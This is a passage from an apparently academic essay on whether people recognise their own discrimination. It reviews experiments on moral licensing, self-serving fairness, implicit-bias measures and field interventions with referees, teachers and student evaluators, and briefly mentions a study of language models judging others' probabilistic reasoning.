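Any bias would be easiest to see among borderline candidates, because nearly everyone accepts the strong ones and rejects the weak ones, but this does not fully explain the pattern. Suppose that each student's impression of a candidate varies along a bell curve, and that being Black lowers it by a fixed amount. A penalty large enough to reduce the acceptance rate for borderline candidates from 76% to 45% would also reduce the rate for strong candidates from 85% to about 58%. The actual rate for strong Black candidates was 91%.

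Statistical discrimination is a more serious alternative. People have more reason to rely on group averages when they know less about the individual, and a mixed record may be less informative than a uniformly strong or weak one. A student who held low expectations of Black candidates could therefore have discriminated mainly in borderline cases, without feeling uneasy. The percentages fit self-deception, but they also fit students who knew they were prejudiced and waited for a case in which nobody would notice.

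### Choices that go round in a circle

The economists Tom Cunningham and Jonathan de Quidt have developed a model that can detect such an influence from choices alone. Its logic has four steps:

1. Each option has several attributes. A job candidate, for example, has a gender and a main qualification.
2. When a person compares two options, she weighs the attributes in which they differ.
3. An implicit preference has more influence when the options also differ in other ways, and less when they differ only in the attribute it concerns.
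4. A researcher therefore compares choices in which gender is the only difference with choices in which it is mixed with something else. If no single ranking of the candidates can explain all the choices, an implicit preference may be responsible.

Suppose a manager is comparing four candidates. Adam and Diane have a good degree, while Beth and Carl have long experience. The manager values the degree 1 point more than the experience. If two candidates differ only in gender, she gives the woman 1 extra point, perhaps to make sure she is being fair. If they also differ in qualifications, she gives the man 2 extra points.

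| Candidates | Points for gender | Points for qualification | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (degree) or Beth (experience) | 2 to Adam | 1 to Adam | Adam |
| Beth (experience) or Carl (experience) | 1 to Beth | None | Beth |
| Carl (experience) or Diane (degree) | 2 to Carl | 1 to Diane | Carl |
| Diane (degree) or Adam (degree) | 1 to Diane | None | Diane |

She prefers Adam to Beth, Beth to Carl, Carl to Diane, and Diane to Adam. She would have chosen Adam over Diane if she simply preferred men, and Diane over Carl if she cared only about degrees. No fixed ranking of the four candidates could produce these choices, however she weighs degrees, experience and gender.

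People also make careless choices, and someone who tossed a coin each time would produce this circle once in 16 attempts. Researchers can deal with this by repeating the choices or by looking at many people. A person with a fixed ranking can make at most three of the four choices in the table. So if the percentages of people who make each choice total more than 300%, some people can't be following a fixed ranking. This holds even if each person is asked to make only one of the four decisions. Random choices would bring the total closer to 200%.

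The model can show that gender influenced the manager's choices in a way that would not appear in a direct comparison, but it does not show that she was unaware of this. She may be hiding a preference for men, which is easier when the candidates differ in other ways. Or she may follow a rule such as "if two candidates are equally qualified, take the woman", which does not apply to Adam and Beth. A researcher would still have to ask her to find out whether she has a fairness blind spot.

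### Moral credentials

Acting fairly once might make a person less careful the next time, an effect Benoît Monin and Dale Miller called moral credentials. In an experiment they published in 2001, participants first picked the best of several applicants for a job. For some participants, the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man, and nearly all of them chose that person. All participants then considered a second job, such as one in a police force hostile to Black officers, and said whether it would suit one group better. Those who had chosen a woman or a Black man were more willing to say that a job suited a man or a white person. In another experiment, the effect appeared even when the person who would see the second answer did not know about the first. Monin and Miller took this as a sign that people had been reassuring themselves, not just building a reputation.

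Retests have weakened the evidence for the broader idea of moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel freer to do a bad one. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues failed three times, once with 940 participants, to replicate an experiment in which people who had written about their own good qualities gave less to charity. The next year, Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of licensing and found an average effect of d = 0.31. But journals tend to publish positive results, which makes such averages too high. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method lowered the estimate to 0.18 and another to about zero.

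A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found much stronger moral licensing when people knew that others were watching. Credentials may therefore do more to protect people from criticism than to mislead them about themselves. Either way, they are a weak explanation for why people fail to notice that they discriminate.

### Unfairness in one's own favour

Daniel Batson's experiments on moral hypocrisy are the best known of many studies of people who bend a fairness rule for their own benefit. In 1997, he and his colleagues had participants assign two tasks, one to themselves and the other to a person they would not meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers told participants that most people considered a coin toss the fairest method, and gave them a coin. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine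 of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine out of ten people only about 1% of the time. Those who tossed the coin nevertheless rated their own conduct as more moral than the other participants rated theirs.

If nobody has said what heads means, participants can decide after the toss. But people still favoured themselves in a later experiment in which labels on the coin showed who would get which task. Some must have seen that they had lost and taken the better task anyway, perhaps after deciding that the first toss was only for practice. But when participants sat in front of a mirror, those who used the coin divided the tasks about equally. The mirror did not let anyone else see the result. Batson's explanation is that the mirror makes people compare their behaviour with their standards, which they otherwise avoid doing.

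People can also avoid finding out whether they are being unfair. In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007, one player, the dictator, chose between $6 for herself with $1 for her partner, and $5 for each of them. In this version, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the dictator saw only her own payments of $6 and $5. Her partner's payments were equally likely to be $1 and $5, respectively, or the reverse. She could click a button to find out for free, but 44% of dictators did not. When the payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split. Dana and colleagues said that the dictators had used their "moral wiggle room".

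This result has held up well. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Linh Vu and colleagues found that 40% of participants avoided such information, and that altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid it. But ignorance can also prevent unfairness. In Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's experiment, some participants declined to learn their partner's team, and without knowing it they could not discriminate by team. Fairness might have required them to ignore the team anyway, whereas the information that Dana's dictators avoided would have helped them to be fair.

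Some people will even pay to get out of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Dana and other colleagues in which dictators first decided how to divide $10. They could then take $9 and leave, and the partner would get nothing and never hear about the game. Eleven of the 40 took this offer, including nine who had planned to share. They could have had $10 by keeping everything, so money alone does not explain their choice. They seem to have cared about what the partner would think or feel, which need not involve self-deception.

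### Choosing a convenient idea of fairness

People can also change their idea of what fairness requires. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) describes a study in which students imagined that they had worked either 7 or 10 hours marking exams alongside someone who had worked the other amount. Those who imagined working 7 hours were more than twice as likely as the others to favour equal pay, while those who imagined working 10 more often wanted to pay by the hour. Researchers also asked experienced negotiators in Pennsylvania which school districts were comparable to their own for setting teachers' pay, and union presidents listed districts with higher average salaries than school board presidents did. Strikes had been more common where the two sides' lists differed more.

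Konow reanalysed nine experiments with real money to see how stakes and information affect such biases. In one of them, dictators said they would keep 62% of an imaginary $5, but kept 78% of a real $5. Doubling the real sum to $10 made no clear difference (77%). With imaginary money, 48% of people chose an equal split, compared with around 20% with real money. So people asked about a hypothetical case may sincerely overestimate their own fairness.

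Konow found that relevant information generally made outcomes less biased, even though it could also give people more excuses. People disagreed more, however, when they had several ideas of fairness to choose from. They were less biased when they learned the facts of a case before they knew which side they were on. Konow therefore attributes much of the bias to self-deception, in which people process information so that they can believe their unfair treatment of others is fair.

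*Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices* (Amasino, Pace and van der Weele, 2023) tested a similar explanation by measuring people's views of fairness directly. Its 600 dictators first earned money by completing tasks. A random half received three times as much per correct answer as the other half. Each dictator then divided the joint earnings of two people, one paid at the high rate and the other at the low rate.

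For example, suppose a high-paid worker gives 8 correct answers at 30p each and a low-paid worker gives 12 at 10p each. They have earned £2.40 and £1.20, or £3.60 together. Three common rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | High-paid worker | Low-paid worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | £1.80 | £1.80 |
| **By correct answers** | £1.44 | £2.16 |
| **By money earned** | £2.40 | £1.20 |

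Somebody who wants to keep more of the money can find a respectable rule that allows it. Dictators with the high pay rate did keep more, and they also had different views of what was fair. When they then divided money between two other people, they still favoured the person with the high rate, even though they had nothing to gain. Amasino and colleagues found that this was mainly due to the change in the dictators' own views of fairness. The dictators' pay rate had no significant effect on what they thought other people considered fair. They also expected other people's pay rates to bias those people's views, which resembles the tendency to see bias more readily in others.

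Some people break their own rule without changing it. Czarnik looked at 29 games in which low earners could have followed their own earlier idea of fairness and still kept the full share they had called fair for themselves. In 23 of them (79%), they took too much from the richer player anyway.

These experiments show how a person might break a principle and still think well of herself, so they are evidence about self-deception. They do not show discrimination between groups, because Batson's participants favored themselves over one other person and might have treated anybody else the same way.

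Even Amasino and colleagues' dictators, who favoured people with the same pay rate as themselves, may have been applying a newly adopted rule consistently. Paying people according to the money they earned favours high-paid workers as a group, but someone can defend that rule without caring who belongs to the group. A researcher could turn any of these experiments into a test of discrimination by varying the partner's group. In Dana and colleagues' game, for instance, players might be less willing to click the button when the partner is an outsider, which would mean they were using the same wiggle room to treat two groups differently.

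### Condemning others for using group averages

People can also apply different standards to the same judgement depending on who makes it. In 2019, Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji asked participants to imagine a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery.

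Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says how much the first estimate should matter to the second. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, and that 60% of doctors but only 2% of nurses perform surgery. If the man performed surgery, the probability that he is the doctor is

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02) ≈ 99%

If the woman did, the probability that she is the doctor is

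(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 93%

The man and the woman did the same thing, but a person who follows Bayes' rule will be slightly more confident that the man is the doctor. Participants' own estimates followed the rule fairly closely. Yet they rated somebody else who had made this kind of judgement as less intelligent and less moral, and often used the word "sexist". Cao and colleagues called this Bayesian hypocrisy.

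In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave similar tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet across five experiments with over 5,000 trials. Both models handled the probabilities about as well as people did. Both also condemned a person who had reasoned the same way, more strongly than the human participants did. Newer models have replaced both, so the result may not apply to current systems.

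The parallel between the models and people is also inexact, at least in the surgery task. In 99–100% of trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would have to be the doctor, and the correct final answer would be 100% regardless of the person's gender. Claude gave that answer in all 210 sessions where the researchers asked about surgery rates first. When they asked about those rates last, its median answer was 95%. Human participants were less sensitive to the order of the questions. Vitali and Banaji describe the models' reasoning as more rigid and rule-based than people's.

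This inconsistency comes close to a fairness blind spot. Someone who calls another person sexist for using a group average seems to believe that group membership should make no difference to such judgements, and her own estimates break that rule. But she may hold a narrower rule. She might think it acceptable to estimate a probability when a researcher asks for one, and still distrust someone else who reaches the same conclusion, because she does not know what else that person believes about women. She might also admit, if asked, that she had used the same average. Otherwise, she may see her own estimate as a plain fact about hospitals and the other person's as prejudice, as we would expect from naive realism.

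## How well people can detect their own bias when asked

After someone has judged a long series of people by a fixed standard, a researcher can ask her whether she treated two groups alike and check her answer against her judgments. In *The Judgment Bias Task* (2018), Axt, Nguyen and Nosek did this in nine experiments with more than 9,000 participants.

In most of the experiments, participants chose members for an academic honour society. They reviewed 64 applications one at a time and had to accept about half. Each application listed two grade averages, the strength of the recommendation letters and an interview score, and the researchers told participants to weigh all four equally. On a common scale, the four added up to 14 for the stronger half of the applicants and 13 for the weaker half. Participants made the right decision about two-thirds of the time. Each application also showed something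 irrelevant, such as an attractive or unattractive face, or the logo of a university. The researchers assigned these details so that attractive and unattractive applicants, for example, were equally qualified as groups.

Since every decision is right or wrong, the researchers could work out how high a bar each participant set for each group. The calculation needs the share of stronger applicants that the participant accepted (H) and the share of weaker ones that she accepted by mistake (F). The acceptance threshold is

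c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A threshold of zero means that she was as likely to accept a strong applicant as to reject a weak one. A negative threshold means that she was lenient.

In the first experiment, students at the University of Virginia accepted 76.3% of the stronger applicants with attractive faces and 36.6% of the weaker ones. For applicants with unattractive faces, the figures were 69.9% and 28.0%. This gives

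Attractive: −½ × (0.72 − 0.34) = −0.19

Unattractive: −½ × (0.52 − 0.58) = 0.03

The students held attractive applicants to a lower standard. Out of 32 applicants of each kind, they accepted about 18 attractive ones and 16 unattractive ones.

### People who believed they had been fair

After the task, participants rated how they had treated the two groups and how they had wanted to treat them, on seven-point scales whose midpoint meant equal treatment. The table shows the difference between the two thresholds in standardised units (d). Positive numbers mean participants favoured attractive people or their own group.

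| Who was judging, and whom they could favour | Everyone | Those who wanted to be fair | Those who said they had been fair | Share who said they had been fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Online sample: attractive applicants** | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 82% |
| **Virginia students: own university** | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 64% |
| **North Carolina students: own university** | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 70% |
| **Democrats: own party** | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 66% |
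| **Republicans: own party** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 79% |
| **White people: own race, in dating** | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.14 | 40% |

In the research by Axt and colleagues, people who said they had been fair were still somewhat biased as a group, although the figures for North Carolina students and Republicans are too small to distinguish from chance. In the online sample, 86% wanted to be fair and 82% thought they had been, so at least 68% must have said both. The research comes closer to direct evidence of fairness blind spots than any of the money games, because it recorded what participants were aiming for, what they did and what they believed they had done. However, the applicants were invented and no money was at stake.

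The bias that people overlooked was also small. Among Virginia students who said they had been fair, the two thresholds differed by 0.10, or about one extra applicant out of 32. A fair judge who made as many mistakes as these students would, by chance, accept at least three more applicants from one university than from the other in roughly half of all sessions. Nobody could be expected to notice a gap of one, and a student who suspected it might still have thought "equally" was the most accurate answer on the scale.

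Some participants may also have lied. Democrats who said they had been fair had a gap of 0.05 between their thresholds, and the remaining third must have averaged about 0.5. If one in ten of those who claimed to be fair had lied and behaved like the remaining third, that would explain the entire 0.05 gap. Among the Virginia students, about four in ten would need to have lied, which is much harder to believe. So the evidence of sincere error is stronger for universities than for political parties.

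The dating experiment supports the same conclusion. White participants decided which profiles they would consider dating, and only 40% said they had treated the races equally. This 40% slightly favoured Black profiles. Axt and colleagues suggest that people feel comfortable admitting racial preferences in dating, so those who claim to be fair mostly mean it. If so, some of the people who claimed to be fair in the other experiments probably felt pressure to say so.

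### Partial awareness

People could partly detect their own bias. Those who thought they had favoured a group more tended to have done so. The correlation between perceived and actual bias was 0.15 for attractiveness in the online sample, 0.30 for the Virginia students, 0.47 for politics and 0.62 for race in dating.

These correlations probably understate what people knew, because a task that takes six minutes measures one person's bias imprecisely. When Axt and colleagues split each session into two halves and compared them, the reliability of the bias score was 0.78 for dating and 0.61 for politics, but only 0.14 for the Virginia students. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

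Politics: 0.47 / √0.61 ≈ 0.60

Dating: 0.62 / √0.78 ≈ 0.70

The correction assumes that luck in the task did not affect people's answers. Someone who happened to accept many applicants from her own party may have remembered doing so, in which case the corrected figures are too high.

People's reports of their own bias seem to contain real information about who is more biased, but to understate how much bias they have. People who report no bias at all tend to have some.

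Comparing candidates directly did not help people notice their bias. In the last experiment, some participants saw two equally qualified applicants side by side, one attractive and one unattractive. They were about as biased as people who saw the applicants one at a time (d = 0.24 versus 0.29), yet more of them said they had been fair (73% versus 67%). Axt and colleagues suspect that looks come to mind less readily than race or gender as a source of bias. Decisions to accept or reject also give people no numbers to compare, unlike offers of money.

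### Predicting one's own result on an implicit measure

Research on implicit measures seems at first to show much better self-knowledge. In the best-known measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort faces and words with two keys. In one round, for example, they press one key for white faces and pleasant words and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairing. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a score in favour of white people. Psychologists long assumed that such scores reflect attitudes people do not know they have.

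In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues explained the test to participants and asked them to predict their results for five pairs of social groups before taking it. Participants predicted well. *Awareness and Calibration* reports a median correlation of 0.65 between each participant's five predictions and five results. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 replications and found a corrected average correlation of 0.56, with lower accuracy online and among the general public. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to other implicit measures.

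These correlations reflect the pattern of a person's scores but not their level. Suppose a participant's results favour white over Black people strongly, young over old people moderately and thin over fat people slightly. If she predicts a moderate, a slight and no preference, her correlation is perfect because the order and spacing are right, but every prediction is too low. Goedderz (2023) reports that people who predict the pattern of their results also systematically underestimate and mislabel those results. This helps explain why people who predict well can still be surprised by their results.

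People who accurately predict their results on a bias test may not be relying on introspection. *A Patchier Picture Still* raises the possibility that accurate prediction requires it, since people cannot observe their own behaviour on a test before they take it. But they can observe how they have behaved elsewhere, and they know which groups their society looks down on. A participant could predict accurately by guessing what most people would get.

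Researchers can test this by checking whether people predict their own scores better than others could. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, participants' predictions of their own scores for five common gender stereotypes were more accurate than predictions based on other people's answers or shared norms, so they knew something specific to themselves. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi, who began with different expectations, published a much larger test in 2023. Across eight experiments, about 8,000 people predicted their scores for a wide range of targets, including many about which they could have learned little from their culture. Their predictions were far more accurate than those of observers who knew only their age, gender and similar facts.

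Morris and Kurdi also found that accuracy varied widely between people and targets, and that some of this accuracy came from inference. Predictions depended more on what people openly felt about a target than on their implicit score. So participants' advantage over observers might not come from introspecting on an implicit attitude at all. A participant who knows she likes dogs more than cats can guess that a test will show the same preference, using knowledge that an observer may lack.

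*Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* (Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations by creating new attitudes in the laboratory. Eight experiments with 6,794 people introduced unfamiliar targets and shifted participants' stated opinions of them in one direction and their implicit reactions in the other. Participants often predicted that their implicit scores had moved in the opposite direction to the actual change.

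An earlier version, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, gives the effect sizes. Open opinions moved by 0.59 standardised units and predictions moved by 0.37 in the same direction, while implicit scores moved by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Predictions were still associated with implicit scores among people whose open and implicit reactions agreed (β = 0.35), but hardly at all among those whose reactions differed (β = 0.06). In *The Explicit Anchor*, Nudler, Morris and Kurdi found the same pattern with made-up words and 3,182 participants. When the two kinds of reaction conflicted, predictions were less accurate than guessing.

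A person with a fairness blind spot sincerely feels equally warm towards both groups, but her quick responses favour one. If people estimate their implicit attitudes from their explicit ones, she will wrongly predict that she has no bias. Average accuracy will still be high, because this method works for everyone whose explicit and implicit attitudes agree.

There is some evidence that people can introspect on their implicit attitudes. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) flashed an unfamiliar image 30 times at some of their 204 participants, too briefly for them to see it consciously. Only these participants later predicted their implicit reactions to it accurately. The study was small, and repeated exposure can also make people openly like a thing, so they may have inferred their implicit reactions from their conscious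 ones. However, attitudes that Kurdi and colleagues had created only minutes earlier may be harder to introspect on than feelings people have had since childhood.

### What counts as implicit bias

Even a perfect prediction would not show whether people notice when they discriminate. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, argue that psychologists have confused implicit bias with bias on implicit measures. They define implicit bias as an unconscious effect on behaviour of social category cues, such as signs of someone's race or gender. To show implicit bias, a researcher must show that a cue affected someone's behaviour and that the person was unaware of the effect.

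An IAT score meets the first requirement but usually not the second, because most people notice during the test that they have slowed down and started making mistakes when the pairing changes. A participant who thinks, "This is harder with Black faces and pleasant words", is aware that race affects her responses, even if she regrets it. Gawronski and colleagues also object to explaining biased behaviour by saying that people "have" an implicit bias when the behaviour is the only evidence for that bias.

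Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022), a blog reply, objects that their definition reserves the term "implicit bias" for something that no scientific evidence supports, because nobody has shown that prejudice is unconscious. *The “implicit bias” wording is a relic* accepts the distinction but proposes dropping the word "implicit", because it has acquired too many meanings, and using the term "unconscious social categorization effect" instead.

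The objection about evidence seems to overlook that someone who is conscious of a prejudice may still not notice its effect on a decision. But the critics are right that unawareness needs proof. In a later review, *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, Gawronski and Corneille (2024) found that strong evidence for any of these three kinds of unawareness is "surprisingly scarce".

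### How weakly implicit measures predict behaviour

An implicit measure could still help predict how someone will act. In 2019, Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 research reports on the IAT and behaviour between groups, covering about 36,000 people. When they used the IAT and openly stated attitudes together to predict behaviour, the IAT had a coefficient of β = 0.14 and stated attitudes had one of 0.11. With a correlation of 0.14, a person who scores above average on the IAT has about a 54% chance of also discriminating more than average.

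The results depended heavily on the quality of the research. In 13 studies with good methods, where the test and the behaviour were closely matched, the average correlation was 0.37, which would raise that chance to 62%. In six studies with poor methods, it was 0.02. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski argue in *Understanding Implicit Bias* that implicit bias research remains worthwhile despite the low averages, and Gawronski (2019) likewise thinks the criticism does not make implicit bias irrelevant to discrimination. Both positions are compatible with a score being nearly useless for deciding whether a particular person discriminates.

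In Axt and colleagues' experiments, participants' bias in accepting applicants or dating profiles correlated with their implicit scores at between −0.02 and 0.29. It correlated more strongly with their own reports of how they had treated the two groups, in the experiments on attractiveness, universities, politics and dating. Among the Virginia students, for instance, the correlation was 0.30 for their own reports and −0.02 for the IAT. The self-reports had an advantage because participants gave them just after the task, when they could still remember some of their decisions. Still, a researcher who wants to know whether people discriminated seems to learn more by asking them directly than by testing their reaction times.

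### Four things a person might not know

Holroyd (2014) also separates unawareness of an association from unawareness of its influence. The player with twenty partners could miss either of these, or two further things:

1. **Her attitude.** She may not realise that she feels warmer towards her own group. The experiments in which people predict their implicit scores test this kind of knowledge, and only this kind.
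2. **Its effect on a choice.** She may know about the warm feeling but not that it added something to the gift she has just made. Nisbett and Wilson tested this with stockings, where what people failed to recognise was the influence of position.
3. **The resulting pattern.** She may not know that insiders received more over the twenty rounds. Axt and colleagues tested this when they asked participants how they had treated the two groups. So did Carlson and colleagues when they asked dictators how much they had given, though that pattern concerned selfishness.
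4. **The breach of her principle.** She may know about the gap and not see that it conflicts with what she believes about equal treatment.

A person can know any one of these without knowing the others. The player might predict her IAT score exactly but not know what she gave to whom. Or she might keep a careful record of her gifts and attribute the gap between them to chance. Hahn's findings and Axt's do not contradict each other, because people can have a fair idea of their attitudes and still wrongly believe that those attitudes did not affect a decision.

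### Whether people know how they chose

Recent research suggests that people know more about how particular considerations affect their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between options such as homes to rent, then report how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with a computer model's estimates, based on the choices themselves. For example, if someone regularly accepts £100 more in rent to save ten minutes on the way to work, her choices show how she weighs time against money. Across five studies, the reports and estimates agreed enough to challenge the common view that people have little insight into how they decide.

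However, people are happy to base a choice on rent or travel time. Someone weighing these has probably been thinking about them, and Ericsson and Simon expected people to report accurately on what they had been thinking about. Someone who wants to be fair doesn't want to think about her partner's group, and she may have good reason not to want it to affect her decision.

The same method could test this. For the Virginia students, coming from their own university was worth roughly an eighth of the one-point difference between strong and weak applicants, or about three extra points out of 100 on the interview. A researcher could ask each student how many interview points the university and a better reference had each been worth to her. If students were accurate about references but said "none" for the university, they would lack insight specifically into the influence they disapproved of. Inaccurate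 answers about both would mean the problem was introspection in general.

Metacognition, the monitoring and judgement of one's own thinking, may work less well when there is no right answer to check against. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) had 300 people choose between taking one sum of money for themselves and giving another sum to somebody else, then judge which number was larger in the same pairs. Measures such as confidence and response time were more closely related to people's behaviour in the number comparisons than in the choices about giving. These analyses were exploratory, and the study did not involve anyone's group membership. But the results suggest caution when a player says she is certain she was fair, since her certainty may be less informative than the same certainty about which of two numbers is larger.

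Psychologists have seldom tested directly whether people are aware of even the best-known errors in their own judgement. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* that psychologists usually assume people are unaware of biases such as anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it. Their own experiments, with 727 participants, covered 11 such biases.

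Researchers have paid the least attention to whether people recognize that they have breached their own principle of equal treatment. Axt and colleagues asked participants whether they had wanted to treat both groups equally, but only after the task, and wanting to follow the rules of an exercise is weaker than believing in equal treatment. They also did not show participants the gap in their thresholds and ask whether it was acceptable. *Facing one's implicit biases*, by Hahn and Gawronski, came somewhat closer. In three of its six studies, people who had predicted their own IAT results for minority groups became more willing to acknowledge that they were racially biased. Apparently they had already been able to notice these reactions and had needed a reason to pay attention to them. However, they acknowledged being biased in general, not that a particular decision had broken their own rule.

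## What feedback, warnings and hiding group membership do

People who admit to being racially biased may go on treating others as they did before. Changing their scores on an implicit measure doesn't seem to help much either. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of procedures meant to change such scores. Some procedures changed the scores slightly, but those changes did not lead to changes in behaviour. It is better to judge a remedy by what people do afterwards, such as the fouls they call, the grades they give or the applicants they shortlist.

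### Basketball referees before and after the publicity

In May 2007, newspapers and television networks across the United States reported a finding by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers that players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) received more fouls when the referees were of another race. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compared the four seasons before the publicity with the four seasons after it.

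Black and white players tend to play different roles on the court, so a difference in their fouls proves little. Pope and colleagues looked instead at whether that difference changed with the race of the three referees. These are the average fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a game:

| Referees | White players, before | Black players, before | White players, after | Black players, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
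| **None white** | 5.13 | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.05 |
| **All three white** | 4.67 | 4.23 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

Before the publicity, white players received 0.73 more fouls than Black players from crews with no white referees, but only 0.44 more from all-white crews. Afterwards, the two gaps were almost equal (0.48 and 0.47). Allowing for differences between individual players and referees, Pope and colleagues estimated that a crew entirely of another race called 0.23 extra fouls on a player per 48 minutes before the publicity and none after it. The figure for 1991 to 2002 was 0.18, so the bias had not been fading before the publicity.

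This bias amounted to about one extra foul in every four full games, so a referee could hardly have discovered it by watching himself. Its disappearance is less certain than it looks. If the bias had stayed the same, a change this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The bias could have persisted in the later seasons at up to three-quarters of its former size without showing up clearly in the data.

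Pope and colleagues found no sign that the league had reduced the bias by other means. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, the share of mixed-race crews barely changed, and league officials denied having discussed the study with referees or changed their training. The published version, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), mentions that players may have adjusted too. The main alternative explanation is that referees never recognised the bias in themselves and became careful because people across the country were watching for it. Nobody knows whether a private letter to each referee would have had the same effect.

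### Teachers who learned their own test results

In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024) offered private feedback to 533 teachers in 65 schools in northern Italy. The teachers took an Implicit Association Test that paired immigrant and Italian names with words such as "smart" and "lazy". In a random half of the schools, teachers could receive their results by email just before they decided end-of-semester grades. In the other half, they had to wait until afterwards. More than 80% of the teachers asked for their results.

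Grades ran from 3 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark. The gap between Italian and immigrant students was 0.35 points smaller in the schools where teachers got the early email, because immigrant students received about 0.2 points more and Italian students about 0.15 less. Immigrant students were also about 6 percentage points less likely to fail. That semester, 31% of them failed at least one of the two subjects. The researchers took the grades from official records without the teachers' knowledge, so teachers had little reason to change their grading to impress them.

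But the other schools received no message before grading, so any email about prejudice might have worked, whatever score it contained. Alesina and colleagues tested this online with 179 other teachers. All of them received a general message about bias, and half also received their own result. Three weeks later, the teachers graded ten short tests with randomly assigned names. On average, receiving a personal result did not change how teachers graded tests with immigrant names relative to those with Italian names. It did change grading among teachers with strong stereotypes, who responded to their own results but not to the general message.

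The effect came from the roughly 80% of online teachers who had underestimated their bias, so surprise seemed to matter. In the schools, teachers who had said that immigrants and Italians should have equal access to jobs responded more than those who had not. We would expect this if the email had exposed a fairness blind spot, but people who believe in equality may also try harder when somebody raises the subject.

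The email gave teachers a rather imprecise measure of their attitude, but no information about how they had graded anyone. Each teacher in the schools took the test twice, once with male names and once with female names, and the two scores correlated at only 0.28. Some teachers with high scores had probably been grading fairly all along.

### Students who rated their teachers

*Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) reports an experiment at a French university where earlier research had found that male students in particular gave women teachers lower ratings. On three of the university's seven campuses, administrators emailed a random half of the first-year students during the evaluation period and asked them not to discriminate. On two others, the email also presented the earlier findings, with a graph. Students on the remaining two campuses received no email.

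The plain request had no significant effect. On the campuses where students received the evidence, ratings of women rose by about 0.30 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.52), and ratings of men hardly changed. The gap between ratings of men and women fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Women whose students learned more seemed to gain more, which suggests that students were not just adding points for every woman. Students who had not received the email changed their ratings about as much as those who had, apparently because the email started so many conversations.

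A plain request may still work despite this result. The campuses that received the evidence were the only ones that started with a clear gender gap, so students elsewhere had less to correct. With only seven campuses, Boring and Philippe could not rule out this explanation.

Other universities have had mixed results with similar messages. Peterson, Biederman and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching*, added a short warning to the questionnaires in four large courses, and students who saw it rated the women teachers higher. Mitchem, Rupnow and Jaeger (2025), in *Replication of an Intervention to Mitigate Gender Bias in Student Evaluations*, tried such a warning throughout a biology department for three semesters. It sometimes raised women's ratings but often had no effect.

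One warning seems to have backfired. Ayllón and Zamora (2025), in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, randomly divided 14,164 students at the University of Girona into three groups. One group received a link to a video about implicit bias in general, and another to a video about bias against women teachers, which added that this bias often comes from male students. The third group received neither.

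The general video lowered men's ratings by 0.07 points on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on women's, so the gap narrowed. After the more specific video, male students rated women 0.13 points lower than male students in the third group did. The effect was concentrated in the faculties of nursing and of education and psychology, where men were a small minority.

These men may have felt accused. But the French email also singled out male students, and those students raised their ratings of women. The reactions may have differed because the French students saw detailed results from their own university, while the Girona video referred only to "the academic literature". The backlash may also have been partly chance. It was one of a dozen effects in Ayllón and Zamora's main results, and at most 40% of the students who received a link and filled in a questionnaire had watched the video.

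### Naming the bias

Asking people to be fair may fail because they do not know what to look out for. Axt, Casola and Nosek (2019), in *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias*, tested this with more than 7,000 people who chose applicants for an honour society. Some applicants were more attractive than others, and some belonged to the participant's own group, though neither was relevant to the choice. The researchers asked some participants to avoid one of these biases and measured both.

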